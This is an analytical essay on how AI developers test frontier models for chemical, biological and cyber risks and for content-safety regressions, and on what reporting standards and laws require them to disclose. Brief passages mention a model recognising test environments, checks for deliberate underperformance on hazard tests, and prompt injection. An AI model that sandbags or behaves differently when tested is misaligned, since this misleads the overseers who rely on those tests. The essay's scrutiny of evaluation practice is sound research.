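The same average can come from very different results. Suppose ten experts score an average of 3 out of 10 with web access and 4.2 with the model. With the model, all ten might have scored about 4.2, or eight might have scored 3 and two 9. Only in the second case did anyone come close to a complete plan. If one capable person is enough to cause the feared event, those two high scores matter more than the average.

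The high scores are also hard to interpret without knowing how the experts would have done with only the web. If the two strongest experts would still have scored 9, the model added nothing for them, and the other eight must have improved from an average of 1.5 to 3. The best result also tends to rise with the size of the panel. If each expert has a 10% chance of succeeding, a panel of five will include at least one success 41% of the time, and a panel of 30 will include one 96% of the time. Google's results would be easier to interpret if it reported what share of experts succeeded with the model and what share succeeded with the web alone.

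The argument that a model is less dangerous if it needs expert steering is strongest for novices, who don't know which details are missing from an answer or which follow-up question would produce them. The argument is weaker for people with relevant training who lack one specialism, because they may be able to guide the model through the parts they understand.

The card's verdict on the lower, tracked level is harder to follow. Google DeepMind rules out this level because the model lacks the "actionable depth" to complete priority harm journeys, its term for the steps that lead to serious harm. But according to the next row of the same table, some experts got actionable information across the full harm journey in both tested scenarios. The rows may refer to different scenarios, or Google may be distinguishing between what the model offers readily and what experts can extract. *Google DeepMind's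 Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside commentary, points out that the two levels differ only in whether the harm is "significant" or "severe", and that Google doesn't explain how these differ in practice.

An alert by itself doesn't prove that a model is dangerous. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta (2026) distinguishes preliminary screening signals from confirmed risk determinations. Gemini 3.7 Flash produced such a signal, but Google judged that the danger was not confirmed. It still shipped the model with updated safeguards against CBRN misuse and cyber offence, so it did not treat the alert as a false alarm.

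Two months later, Google's findings on Gemini 4 Argon were less reassuring. According to the safety report summary that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon* (thezvi), Google could not rule out that the model, without safeguards, was approaching the critical levels for cyberattacks and biological information, and the tracked level for stealth and situational awareness. Google therefore added safeguards without first establishing that the model had reached those levels. For Gemini 3.7 Flash, it had concluded that it could rule out the critical level for chemical and biological risk "with reasonable confidence".

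Test results can also understate a model's abilities if the model recognizes the test. Google DeepMind found that Gemini 3.7 Flash could tell when it was in a testing environment, although it could not get around the restrictions there. Google's report on Argon includes a section on whether the model noticed the chemical and biological tests and deliberately underperformed.

Mowshowitz sees a trend towards holistic assessment, in which developers run many tests and then judge the results as a whole. He considers the release decisions of the three leading developers reasonable so far. He thinks this method works when a developer has a strong safety culture and follows the spirit of its rules, but fails completely when the developer only wants to appear safe.

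### Tests that can no longer rule out danger

Many capability tests can rule out a danger but can't confirm it. If a model fails a simple task that a dangerous project requires, it probably can't complete the project. A high score shows only that the model meets one of the project's many requirements. Researchers call a test saturated when models score too well for it to separate them or rule anything out, and the developer then has to find other evidence.

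In 2025, Claude Opus 4's scores had improved so much that Anthropic could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific education develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic added stronger safeguards as a precaution. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* examined eight developers and found that public biology benchmarks were common but saturated quickly, and that their implications for real risk were uncertain.

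By February 2026, tests of autonomous research had the same problem. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 defines the relevant threshold as the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Anthropic could easily rule out this ability only if the model scored below a certain level, and the model had roughly reached that level. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on qualitative impressions of how the model handled long, complex tasks, and on a survey of 16 employees.

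None of the 16 believed that Opus 4.6 could fully automate such a job with current or near-future tools, but some thought it could with sufficiently powerful "scaffolding", the software that gives a model tools and organizes its work. On one automated test, the model performed more than twice as well with an experimental scaffold as with Anthropic's standard one. The survey thus measured opinions about a model whose abilities depended heavily on software that was still improving. The sample was also small. Even if Anthropic had picked the 16 employees at random, about one in six of their colleagues could have disagreed with their unanimous answer.

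Anthropic called this kind of assessment difficult and subjective, and it had already promised not to rely on it alone. For every model more capable than Opus 4.5, it would write a sabotage risk report that met the higher threshold's standard, whether or not it believed the model had crossed that threshold, so a mistaken judgment would do less damage. Mowshowitz wrote in *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2 Frontier Alignment* that releasing the model was correct but that Anthropic's process was breaking down and was not on track to give reliable answers for Opus 5.

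Expert judgment can make automated results more worrying, as it did in cybersecurity for Opus 4.6. The model solved about 100% of one set of hacking challenges when it had 30 tries at each, and Anthropic considered all its current cyber tests saturated, which meant their scores could miss further progress. Internal testing revealed abilities that those tests didn't capture, including some that Anthropic had expected only later.

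For biology, Anthropic published both kinds of evidence for Opus 4.6 in detail.

| Test | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Virology questions with images | 48.3% | Experts averaged 22.1% |
| Creative biology questions | 60.3% | People with biology PhDs scored 14% on a subset |
| Six short tasks in computational biology | Crossed the lower threshold on all six | First Claude model to do so |
| Trial of new biological ideas, 20 people with PhDs | About twice the control group's score | No plan that experts broadly judged highly creative or likely to succeed |
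| Trial of written virology protocols, experts with PhDs | 6.6 critical failures out of 18 on average | A result below 1.8 would have been a warning sign |

The first three rows look much worse for safety than the last two. Anthropic judged its automated tests for the next threshold, which concerns substantial help to moderately resourced state programmes, to be largely saturated. It gave more weight to the trials and to the findings of more than a dozen expert red teamers. The red teamers found the model useful for searching the literature and producing ideas quickly, but they also reported invented citations, overconfidence and poor judgment about which ideas were worth pursuing.

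Anthropic used averages and best cases differently in its two trials. In the trial of new ideas, it said in advance that it would be concerned only if the group with the model did significantly better and at least some participants fully succeeded. In the protocol trial, it used only the average number of critical failures. For automated tests, it reported the highest score from any version of the model to estimate the upper limit of the model's abilities. If Google had judged its results only by individual successes, it might have given more weight to the experts who got full answers from Gemini 3.7 Flash.

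Anthropic also made the warning threshold in the protocol trial harder to reach. In earlier rounds, an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures would have been an important signal. After more analysis and advice from experts, Anthropic lowered the threshold to 1.8, which it considered closer to the obstacles people meet when they carry out a complex protocol in a laboratory. Opus 4.6 met neither threshold, so the change did not affect its result.

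In explaining its verdict on biological risk, Anthropic notes that Opus 4.6 was slightly less helpful to experts than Opus 4.5, whose users averaged fewer critical failures (5.6). But participants had three days for the task in the Opus 4.6 trial and four in the Opus 4.5 trial, a difference Anthropic mentions in the card's detailed results. The shorter time limit could explain the extra failures, so they are weak evidence that the newer model was less useful.

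Assessments of later models still relied on experts. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment from September 2026, agrees that this model probably can't replace the rare expertise needed to design a novel chemical or biological weapon. However, the reviewers found that the verdict depended heavily on subjective work by perhaps fewer than ten experts, only three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons.

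The reviewers also questioned an automated test that involved modelling and designing RNA sequences. The human participants had up to three hours, while the model had a two-hour limit on tool use and a budget of one million tokens (units of text), which would cost about $50. The reviewers estimated that the people had two to ten times the model's resources. A model that scores below experts under these limits might match them with a larger budget, so an automated result can understate risk as well as overstate it.

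### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested directly whether AI models help people in a laboratory by having them work in one. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to have access to the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to have the internet without AI. The models had no safety classifiers, so the trial tested how much they could help without that protection.

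The participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. Their five tasks together imitated the steps of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, but they produced only a harmless laboratory virus. Nobody gave them protocols or taught them to use the equipment. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The main outcome was completion of three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

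| Outcome | With AI models | Internet only | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 |
| Growing cells, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
| Growing cells, participants who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 |

The risk ratio is the success rate with AI models divided by the rate without them. For the main outcome, its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters or making success more than two and a half times as likely. The difference is not statistically significant, but that is not evidence that AI has no effect.

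The secondary results lean towards a modest benefit from AI. The group with AI had higher success rates in four of the five tasks. Their advantage in growing cells was not quite statistically significant among all participants (P = 0.059), but was significant among those who attended nearly every session (P = 0.025). The second comparison excludes 25 people who dropped out or missed sessions, so the two groups may no longer be as similar as random assignment made them. People with AI also succeeded at growing cells about six days earlier.

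Hong and colleagues then combined the tasks in a statistical model that they chose after seeing how few people had finished. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. When they divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the group with AI had a higher completion rate in 21. The models seem to have helped people start the tasks and make progress, though few finished.

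The trial was too small for success rates this low. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. At the rates they observed, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, such as a rise in completion from 6.6% to about 12.4%. A rise of that size would matter a great deal if the project were a weapon.

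Benchmarks from around the same time suggested much greater ability. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, scored 39.7% on the virology questions where experts averaged 22.1%. A model can beat experts on those questions and still fail to help a novice, because the benchmark measures the model's own answers while the trial measures what a person achieves with the model's help. Experts wrote the questions in technical language and included the relevant details. A novice has to work out what to ask, recognize a wrong answer and then do the work by hand.

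The trial's records show that the models gave participants usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often produced incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials for the assembly task. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for the model to examine. People who used the models more did not do better at growing cells, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Beginners may learn more from watching someone perform a technique than from reading about it.

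These findings lend some support to Google's argument about Gemini 3.7 Flash that information only an expert can extract is less useful to a novice. They provide little evidence about the experts who did extract it, because Hong and colleagues tested beginners, while Google's panel and Anthropic's protocol trial involved people with years of training.

A trial based on written plans can find a larger benefit because it leaves out the hands-on work. According to *How to solve AI biosecurity*, a forum post, Anthropic's 2025 trial found that Claude Opus 4 improved performance on tasks related to acquiring biological weapons by a factor of 2.53. That figure lies inside the confidence interval for the laboratory trial's main result, although the two trials measured different things. Even a large improvement in planning could lead to only a few extra successes. If novices have a 15% chance of carrying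 out a good plan by hand, and AI raises their chance of having a good plan from 50% to 90%, their overall success rate rises from 7.5% to 13.5%. A trial with 153 people would probably miss that difference.

Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case. They simplified some tasks, supplied the laboratory and materials, and gave participants only four hours of training in how to use AI. One of their funders, the industry body Frontier Model Forum, advised on the design but had no authority over it. Above all, the participants mostly used mid-2025 models, such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and developers have since released several stronger generations. A trial of those older models can't show how much the 2026 models, with their higher benchmark scores, would help people in a laboratory.

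## What reporting standards and laws ask developers to disclose

Anthropic published its expert trials of Claude Opus 4.6 in detail, while Google's model card for Gemini 3.7 Flash gives few details about the experts who tested it. Both companies could choose how much to disclose because few rules specify how developers must report safety tests. A voluntary standard for chemical and biological tests asks for the most, including any disagreements about what the results mean. European and Californian rules are legally binding, but they mainly concern catastrophes, so a rise in hateful or sexual content can easily fall outside them.

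### STREAM, a standard for chemical and biological tests

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a reporting standard for benchmarks that measure chemical and biological abilities. They consulted 23 experts from governments, civil society, universities and AI companies. STREAM has 28 criteria, and a developer earns one point for fully meeting a criterion, half a point for giving the minimum information and no points otherwise. McCaslin and colleagues consider a document sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it fully meets all 28. All the information must be in that one document, so the chain of five references that begins in the Gemini 3.8 Flash card would earn no credit.

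Several criteria concern graders. If a language model grades the answers, the developer must name it, describe its instructions and state whether anyone compared its grades with those of human experts or another automated grader. Full credit also requires a measure of agreement, such as Cohen's kappa. A developer that made no comparison can still get full credit by explaining why. If people grade the answers, the developer must give their qualifications and state whether they worked blind. For full credit, the developer must also report how many people graded each answer and how disagreements were settled.

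McCaslin and colleagues include a sample text for each criterion. In the sample for checking an automated grader, three experts with doctorates in microbiology regrade a random 10% of the answers (192 of 1,920). This is a clear improvement on checking only flagged outputs. The sample reports a rank correlation of about 0.8, which is a weak check on strictness because a grader that gave every answer one point less than the experts would still have a perfect correlation. It also reports that the experts found "no egregious errors" but doesn't define "egregious", even though it is meant as a model of good reporting.

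Developers must report a confidence interval or another measure of uncertainty for their scores, and for full credit they must also report the number of test runs. McCaslin and colleagues expect the mean and maximum scores to be the most informative in most cases, since a single dangerous answer can matter more than the average. The expert tests of Gemini 3.7 Flash produced this kind of gap between the mean and the maximum.

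The last group of criteria covers how the developer interpreted the results. The developer must state what evidence would have changed its conclusion and, for full credit, whether it registered that interpretation in advance. It must also say how long its safety team had to consider the results before release. This would help readers judge a manual review, because reviewers with little time may miss problems.

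The final criterion requires a developer to state whether any notable uncertainties or disagreements arose, or say that there were none. For full credit, the developer must also summarize them and explain how it dealt with them. In the sample text, three of the eight members of a company's core safety team dispute the company's risk rating. One of them finds some qualitative observations from a trial more worrying than the numerical results. An outside panel backs the rating by two votes to one, and the company keeps it but decides to retest the model sooner.

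STREAM is voluntary, and its first version covers only benchmarks. McCaslin and colleagues say that red teaming and trials with human participants need further reporting rules. They also warn that a developer can meet the standard with a badly flawed test if it reports enough for readers to find the flaws. Outsiders can apply the criteria to companies that never adopted them. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applies them to three model reports published in spring 2025, before STREAM existed.

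### Government guidance on automated tests

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has drafted guidance, AI 800-2, on automated benchmarks for language models. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST asked for comments by 31 March 2026 and said it wanted to encourage voluntary adoption. Princeton University responded with *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), which offered findings on how reliably AI agents perform.

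For a companion document on statistical uncertainty, AI 800-3, NIST tested 22 leading language models on three benchmarks. It analysed the results with generalized linear mixed models, which can account for differences in question difficulty. In many cases this measured the uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. Google could use such methods to add the missing margins of error to its tables. However, all three benchmarks have answer keys, so the results don't cover the grader errors that affect content-safety tests.

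An international network of government AI institutes published a best-practice document in July 2026 (NAAIMES, 2026). The document excludes red teaming, including automated tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests. It also excludes the interpretation of results. An evaluator could therefore follow every recommendation and still have no guidance on what to write when reviewers disagree with the grader.

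### Google's score in the Foundation Model Transparency Index

Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) runs the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies on how much they disclose. The December 2025 edition includes CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, which covers Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each indicator, the report gives Google's answer, a score of 0 or 1 and the reason for the score.

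| Indicator | Google's score |
|---|---|
| 44. Results of capability tests | 1 |
| 45. Code and prompts for repeating the capability tests | 0 |
| 46. Overlap between training data and capability tests | 0 |
| 47. List of risks considered | 1 |
| 48. Results of risk tests | 0 |
| 49. Code and prompts for repeating the risk tests | 0 |

In its answer on indicator 48, Google quoted its sentence about false positives and non-egregious losses, but Stanford CRFM found this insufficient. To earn the point, a company must publish precise figures for most of the risks it lists. Google lists ten: six kinds of harmful content and four risks from its Frontier Safety Framework. Stanford found evaluation results for the four framework risks, but only broad test scores for the six kinds of content. It added that the automated red teaming and manual reviews did not supply the missing figures.

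The index's outside assessment of Google's explanation concerns only the lack of numbers. Stanford's example of a good answer gives one attack success rate for each of five risks, with no confidence intervals and no human check of the grader. By that standard, Google could probably have earned the point by publishing figures for two of the six kinds of content, without explaining its manual review. That would have brought the total to six risks out of ten. The index has no legal force, so a company that scores 0 faces only embarrassment.

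### The European Union's code of practice

The EU's AI Act sets binding duties for every general-purpose AI model on the European market. These include technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data, according to TNW's *Google releases Gemini 3.8 Flash and a cybersecurity variant limited to governments* (2026). The transparency chapter of the code of practice (European Commission, 2025) sets out what the documentation should contain, including information for companies that want to build the model into their own systems. This documentation does not have to be public.

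The Act calls the most advanced models "models with systemic risk". According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, their developers must also evaluate the models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and attack. The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes how to carry out these duties. Companies that do not sign the code must show in another way that they comply with the Act. On its page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission lists Google, OpenAI and Anthropic among the signatories, while xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter.

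A signatory normally has to give the Commission's AI Office a Model Report by the time the model goes on the market. The AI Office can allow up to 15 more business days if the company is acting in good faith and sends an interim report. The company may redact the full report only where national security law requires it. The report must include all evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks, so a company can't submit a reassuring expert assessment and leave out an alarming benchmark score. It must also explain how the company ran and scored each test.

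The company must also explain in detail why it considers the risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that explanation. This is the closest the reporting rules come to addressing conflicting results, but they don't specifically require a company to explain why its human reviewers and its automated grader disagreed.

For each relevant evaluation, the report must include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. Five samples are enough to show what the test looks like but too few to check a violation rate. If 2% of a model's outputs break the policy, five random outputs will contain no violation about 90% of the time. The AI Office can ask for a larger sample and would need one to check a developer's manual review.

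The code's glossary gives examples of ways to show that an evaluation is accurate, but a company can choose others. The examples include using large enough samples, testing for statistical significance, and either blinding human annotators or reporting how often they agree. A company may express its estimate of overall risk entirely in words, such as "moderate" or "critical", although the AI Office also receives the test results behind the estimate.

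The public receives much less. Signatories publish a summary of the Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove sensitive commercial information. The summary needs only high-level descriptions of the risk assessment and the safeguards. Signatories don't have to publish one if the new model is as safe as an earlier model that already met the code's conditions.

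Many content-safety regressions may not reach the AI Office either. Every signatory to the code must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The code also mentions violent and hateful content as something to consider when looking for other systemic risks, but each company decides whether its own model poses such a risk. A company that decides hateful content is not a systemic risk can leave the results out of its Model Report.

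Gemini 3.8 Flash, whose multilingual violation rate rose by 5.4 points, may not be subject to the safety chapter. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. TNW reported in September 2026 that Google had not said whether any of its recent Flash models exceeded that threshold.

The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026 and include requesting information, gaining access to models and recalling them, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). For models that were already on the market when the rules took effect in August 2025, enforcement begins in August 2027, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* from AICEP, Portugal's trade agency. The Commission can therefore already enforce the rules for Gemini 3 Pro and its successors, but not yet for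 Gemini 2.5 Flash. It will focus on whether signatories keep to the code, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

If the Commission considered a Gemini regression relevant to systemic risk, it could ask Google for the counts behind the manual review. Google's answer would fall under the Act's confidentiality rules, so readers of the model card might never see it.

### California's SB 53

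The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. When those with annual revenue above $500 million release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, and state how involved outside evaluators were. They can do this in a system card.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that helps with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control. If Gemini is large enough for the law to apply, Google would have to summarize its assessment of whether the model could help someone build a biological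 weapon, but would not have to publish anything about insults or sexual content.

The provision of SB 53 most relevant to conflicting results is its ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Suppose a developer writes that most of the flags in a biological weapons test were false positives, but its reviewers also found that the number of dangerous answers had doubled. California's attorney general could argue that the statement, though true, is misleading. The developer could reply that it made the statement in good faith and that the wording was reasonable, which the law accepts as a defence. SB 53 doesn't set any rules for graders, sample sizes, confidence intervals or human reviewers.

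Large developers must also assess the catastrophic risks of using their models internally. They send summaries of these assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, and the law exempts the summaries from public records requests. An earlier version of the bill would have made the assessments public. According to a committee analysis from the California State Assembly, legislators removed that requirement and reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The $1 million limit applies to each violation, and only the attorney general can sue for the penalty.

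The table compares the public disclosures each standard or law calls for with those that go only to a regulator or another trusted body. "Unconfirmed" again means the answer is unknown.

| | Binding | Public | Regulator or trusted third party only | Conflicting results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STREAM | No | Methods, grader checks, uncertainty and interpretation | Hazardous details | Developers report notable disagreements |
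| NIST AI 800-2 (draft) | No | No required disclosure | Nothing | Unconfirmed |
| Transparency Index | No | Whatever the company chooses to disclose | Nothing | No criterion in the indicators above |
| EU code, safety chapter | Signing is voluntary, but the Act's duties bind | High-level summary, where necessary | All relevant results, methods and samples | No specific reporting rule |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments and results | Summaries of internal-use assessments | No specific rule, but a ban on misleading statements |

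### How clinical trials report harms

CONSORT, a set of guidelines for reporting randomized trials, has an extension on harms. Researchers who follow it define the side effects they looked for and the scale they used to grade them, then report the number of patients in each group and the absolute risk by type and severity. McCaslin and colleagues recommend the main CONSORT guidelines to AI developers who run trials with human participants. Developers could also apply the harms extension to automated tests by reporting severity counts for both the old model and the new one.

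### Developers' objections

The first objection is that disclosure takes too much work. McCaslin and colleagues designed STREAM so that developers mostly describe work they have already done, and they found that a few sentences were enough for many of the criteria. Google must already know its violation rates, how many prompts it used and how many outputs its reviewers read, so it could publish these figures with little extra effort.

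The objection is stronger against new human labelling. If two people each label 2,000 outputs from the old model and 2,000 from the new one, they produce 8,000 labels. At two minutes per label, that is about 270 hours, or roughly a week's work for seven people. Google could afford this, but it released three Flash models in six weeks, so a week would be a noticeable delay. A small company might not be able to afford it. The EU code lets small and medium-sized companies give less detail in their Model Reports.

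Developers also worry that details could help attackers. This is a good reason to withhold working jailbreaks, dangerous answers and the exact steps of a biological test. STREAM lets developers leave such details out if they give them to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and publish a statement from it. But disclosing the number of reviewers or the share of false positives wouldn't help anyone build a weapon. Detailed breakdowns are harder to judge, because a table of violation rates by language would show attackers which language to try first. A developer could give that table to a regulator and publish only the overall rate.

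The third objection concerns trade secrets. Google told Stanford CRFM that figures on computing power could reveal its approach to competitors and that the cost of building its model was highly confidential. These arguments don't apply to violation rates, since OpenAI and Anthropic already publish absolute safety scores. Google gave a better reason for keeping some test prompts private. If its model teams saw them, they could train the model to pass, and the results would no longer be useful for release decisions. That justifies withholding the prompts but not the number of prompts. A developer might also reasonably keep its grader's exact instructions secret and publish the grader's error rates instead.

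Other standards could copy the redaction rules in California's law. A developer may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details from the documents it has to publish, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can. It must also keep the unredacted version for five years.

### A model disclosure

None of these standards or laws would require everything in the following example. It uses the two models from the earlier calculation, in which the true violation rate doubled from 2% to 4%. The figures for severity and agreement are invented. Flagged and unflagged outputs have separate columns so that readers can recalculate the overall rates. One model has four severe failures and the other has three, which is too few to show which model produces more of them.

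> On 10,000 fixed prompts, our grader flagged 12.8% of the new model's outputs (95% interval 12.1–13.5%) and 11.4% of the old model's (10.8–12.0%). We drew 500 flagged and 1,500 unflagged outputs from each model at random. Two outside contractors labelled each output without seeing the model's name or the grader's label, and a third settled most disagreements (kappa was 0.72 before settlement). "Severe" means that the output could help someone cause physical injury. Counting the unresolved cases in the table below as violations, we estimate violation rates of 4.0% (3.3–4.7%) for the new model and 2.0% (1.5–2.5%) for the old one, so the new model does violate more often. Because its rate is below our launch limit of 5%, we released it, but only to adults.
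>
> | Human label | New, flagged | New, unflagged | Old, flagged | Old, unflagged |
> |---|---|---|---|---|
> | Acceptable | 375 | 1,486 | 430 | 1,493 |
> | Mild violation | 112 | 12 | 62 | 6 |
> | Severe violation | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
> | Unresolved | 9 | 2 | 5 | 1 |

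## How much weight to give a developer's own assessment

No binding rule requires a developer to publish the counts behind a manual review of hateful or sexual content. When an automated score gets worse, readers therefore often have only the developer's one-sentence summary of that review to weigh against it. How much weight the summary deserves depends on what the developer would have done if the regression had been serious, including whether it would still have released the model.

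### What a reassuring sentence is worth

Suppose a reader thinks a regression is as likely to be harmless as serious. The developer releases the model and writes that its reviewers found no egregious failures. By Bayes' rule, the reader should update the odds that the regression is harmless as follows:

odds after = odds before × P(statement | harmless) / P(statement | serious)

Here "statement" means that the developer both released the model and wrote the reassuring sentence. Nobody has measured these probabilities, so the numbers below are illustrative.

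A developer whose model has a harmless regression would almost always release it and reassure readers, say 95% of the time. Suppose it would also do so for 85% of serious regressions, because its reviewers work in a hurry or read "egregious" narrowly. A reader who began by thinking a harmless regression and a serious one equally likely would then put the probability of a harmless one at about 53%, which is 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.85).

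Now suppose serious regressions usually stop a launch, so the developer would release the model and write the sentence in only 20% of cases with a serious regression. The odds become 0.95 to 0.20, and belief rises to 83%.

The developer wrote the same words both times, so the difference comes from the release gate, where the developer decides whether a model is safe enough to launch. If the developer would write the sentence for 85% of the serious regressions that got through, the gate must stop about three quarters of all serious regressions. The release alone would then raise the reader's belief to about 81%, and the sentence would add only about two percentage points.

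| What the reader sees | Probability if harmless | Probability if serious | Belief from 20% | Belief from 50% | Belief from 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reassuring sentence, weak gate | 0.95 | 0.85 | 22% | 53% | 91% |
| Reassuring sentence, strict gate | 0.95 | 0.20 | 54% | 83% | 98% |
| Sentence printed in every card, no gate | 1 | 1 | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| Specific explanation that outsiders can check | 0.30 | 0.03 | 71% | 91% | 99% |

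Google's sentence about false positives is close to the third row. It appears in all seven cards since November 2025, even those in which no violation rate rose. If Google would print it whatever the reviewers found, readers learn nothing from it about a particular model, and repeating it adds no evidence. The sentence would be more informative if Google had ever published a card in which reviewers found egregious failures.

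OpenAI's footnote about GPT-5.5 and translation requests is closer to the last row. A developer may not bother to write such a specific explanation even when it is true, but it is much less likely to write a false one, because outsiders could check it by sending the model translation requests. The strength of the evidence depends only on the ratio of these two probabilities, so a statement that is unlikely in both cases can still be strong evidence.

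### How firm release gates are

Readers see cards only for models that met the developer's launch requirements, so they seldom learn how many models failed. In the Gemini 3.8 Flash card, Google DeepMind mentions required launch thresholds only for child safety and doesn't say what they are. Google wrote that the red-team results for Gemini 4 Argon "satisfied required launch thresholds", and Mowshowitz wrote on thezvi that this phrasing did not make him feel great. A threshold could stop most serious regressions or hardly any, depending on where Google set it.

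OpenAI's record suggests that a real regression in content safety doesn't by itself stop a launch. The company released GPT-5.2 Instant while it still thought that part of the jailbreak regression was real. That may have been the right decision, since the regression may not have been serious. Still, assuming that the content safety gate stops three quarters of serious regressions is probably too generous.

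There is better evidence of a gate for catastrophic risks. According to Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is Google’s most ambitious AI model yet*, Google planned to release Argon widely only after testing it with US government agencies and a small group of trusted partners. The same site ran a headline that OpenAI had cancelled its next model because it couldn't be trusted to follow the rules. Cancelling a model is strong evidence of a gate because the developer gives up revenue.

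However, a developer can change its own release criteria. Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, reported that OpenAI had revised its framework for severe risks that April. OpenAI would now consider releasing a model that posed a "critical risk" if a competitor had already released a similar one. Some governance experts praised OpenAI for being clear about its rules, while others were alarmed. Under such a rule, OpenAI's decision to release a model would depend partly on what its rivals had done. Mowshowitz complains that "no one is willing to commit to anything" among the leading developers.

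### What the critics object to

Kevin Bankston, a senior adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank in Washington, called the Gemini 2.5 Pro card "meager". According to Kahn and Nolan, he pointed out that Google had published it three weeks after releasing the model and had left out key results, such as those of red-team attempts to obtain instructions for bioweapons. He suggested that Google either had not finished its safety tests before the release or had a new policy of holding back results until the model reached all users.

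Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, report that Google told Fortune it carried out development and assurance evaluations before the release, but did not answer when asked whether the British or American government institutes had tested the model. They also note that in July 2023 Google promised the White House that it would publish reports on its most powerful models, including the results of adversarial testing.

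A late model card with little detail is consistent with both of Bankston's explanations, so it is weak evidence that the testing was unfinished. It is much stronger evidence that Google fell short of its promise. Google published the fuller technical report in June, nearly three months after the model's release.

Bankston also worried about Google's plan to publish a full safety report only once per model family, because a later version can behave quite differently from the model it builds on. Google now publishes a card for each Flash model, but its conclusion that Gemini 3.8 Flash is unlikely to reach any of Google's capability levels for severe risks relies on the results for Gemini 3.7 Flash and on assessments that found no meaningful new abilities.

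Mowshowitz found the Argon report frustrating because it often focused on the wrong details and gave scores he could not interpret. He also objected to the choice of comparison models. His clearest example was sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, where he said Google picked the comparison that favoured Argon. According to his summary, Argon beats Gemini 3.1 Pro at avoiding forbidden content and Gemini 3.8 Flash at resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads.

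Either comparison can be reasonable, because Gemini 3.1 Pro was the previous model in the most capable class and Gemini 3.8 Flash was the most recent release. But choosing between them after seeing the scores can make the new model look better than it is. If all three models are equally good and their scores differ only by chance, the new model will outscore an older model chosen in advance half the time, but it will outscore at least one of the two older models two thirds of the time. Google could remove this doubt by reporting both comparisons in every row.

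A baseline that no developer controls is better still. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* describes a study in *Science* that compared 11 models with people. The models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. On 2,000 Reddit posts where other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average. A new model could therefore be less sycophantic than its predecessor and still flatter users far more than a person would.

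Critics also compare developers' summaries with their tables. Google wrote that Gemini 3.1 Pro "outperforms" Gemini 3 Pro on safety and tone, but Mowshowitz called the safety numbers "a wash" in the thezvi post *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*. One argument for publishing such figures is that he needed only Google's own to assess the claim.

Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.8 has a different weakness, because Claude models did much of the judging. Opus 4.7 summarized Opus 4.8's training transcripts for reviewers and scored how well Opus 4.8 followed Anthropic's written principles. A version of Opus 4.7 and another Claude model, Mythos Preview, also took part in about 2,600 automated audit sessions. Models from one family share much of their training, so they may agree because they make the same assumptions.

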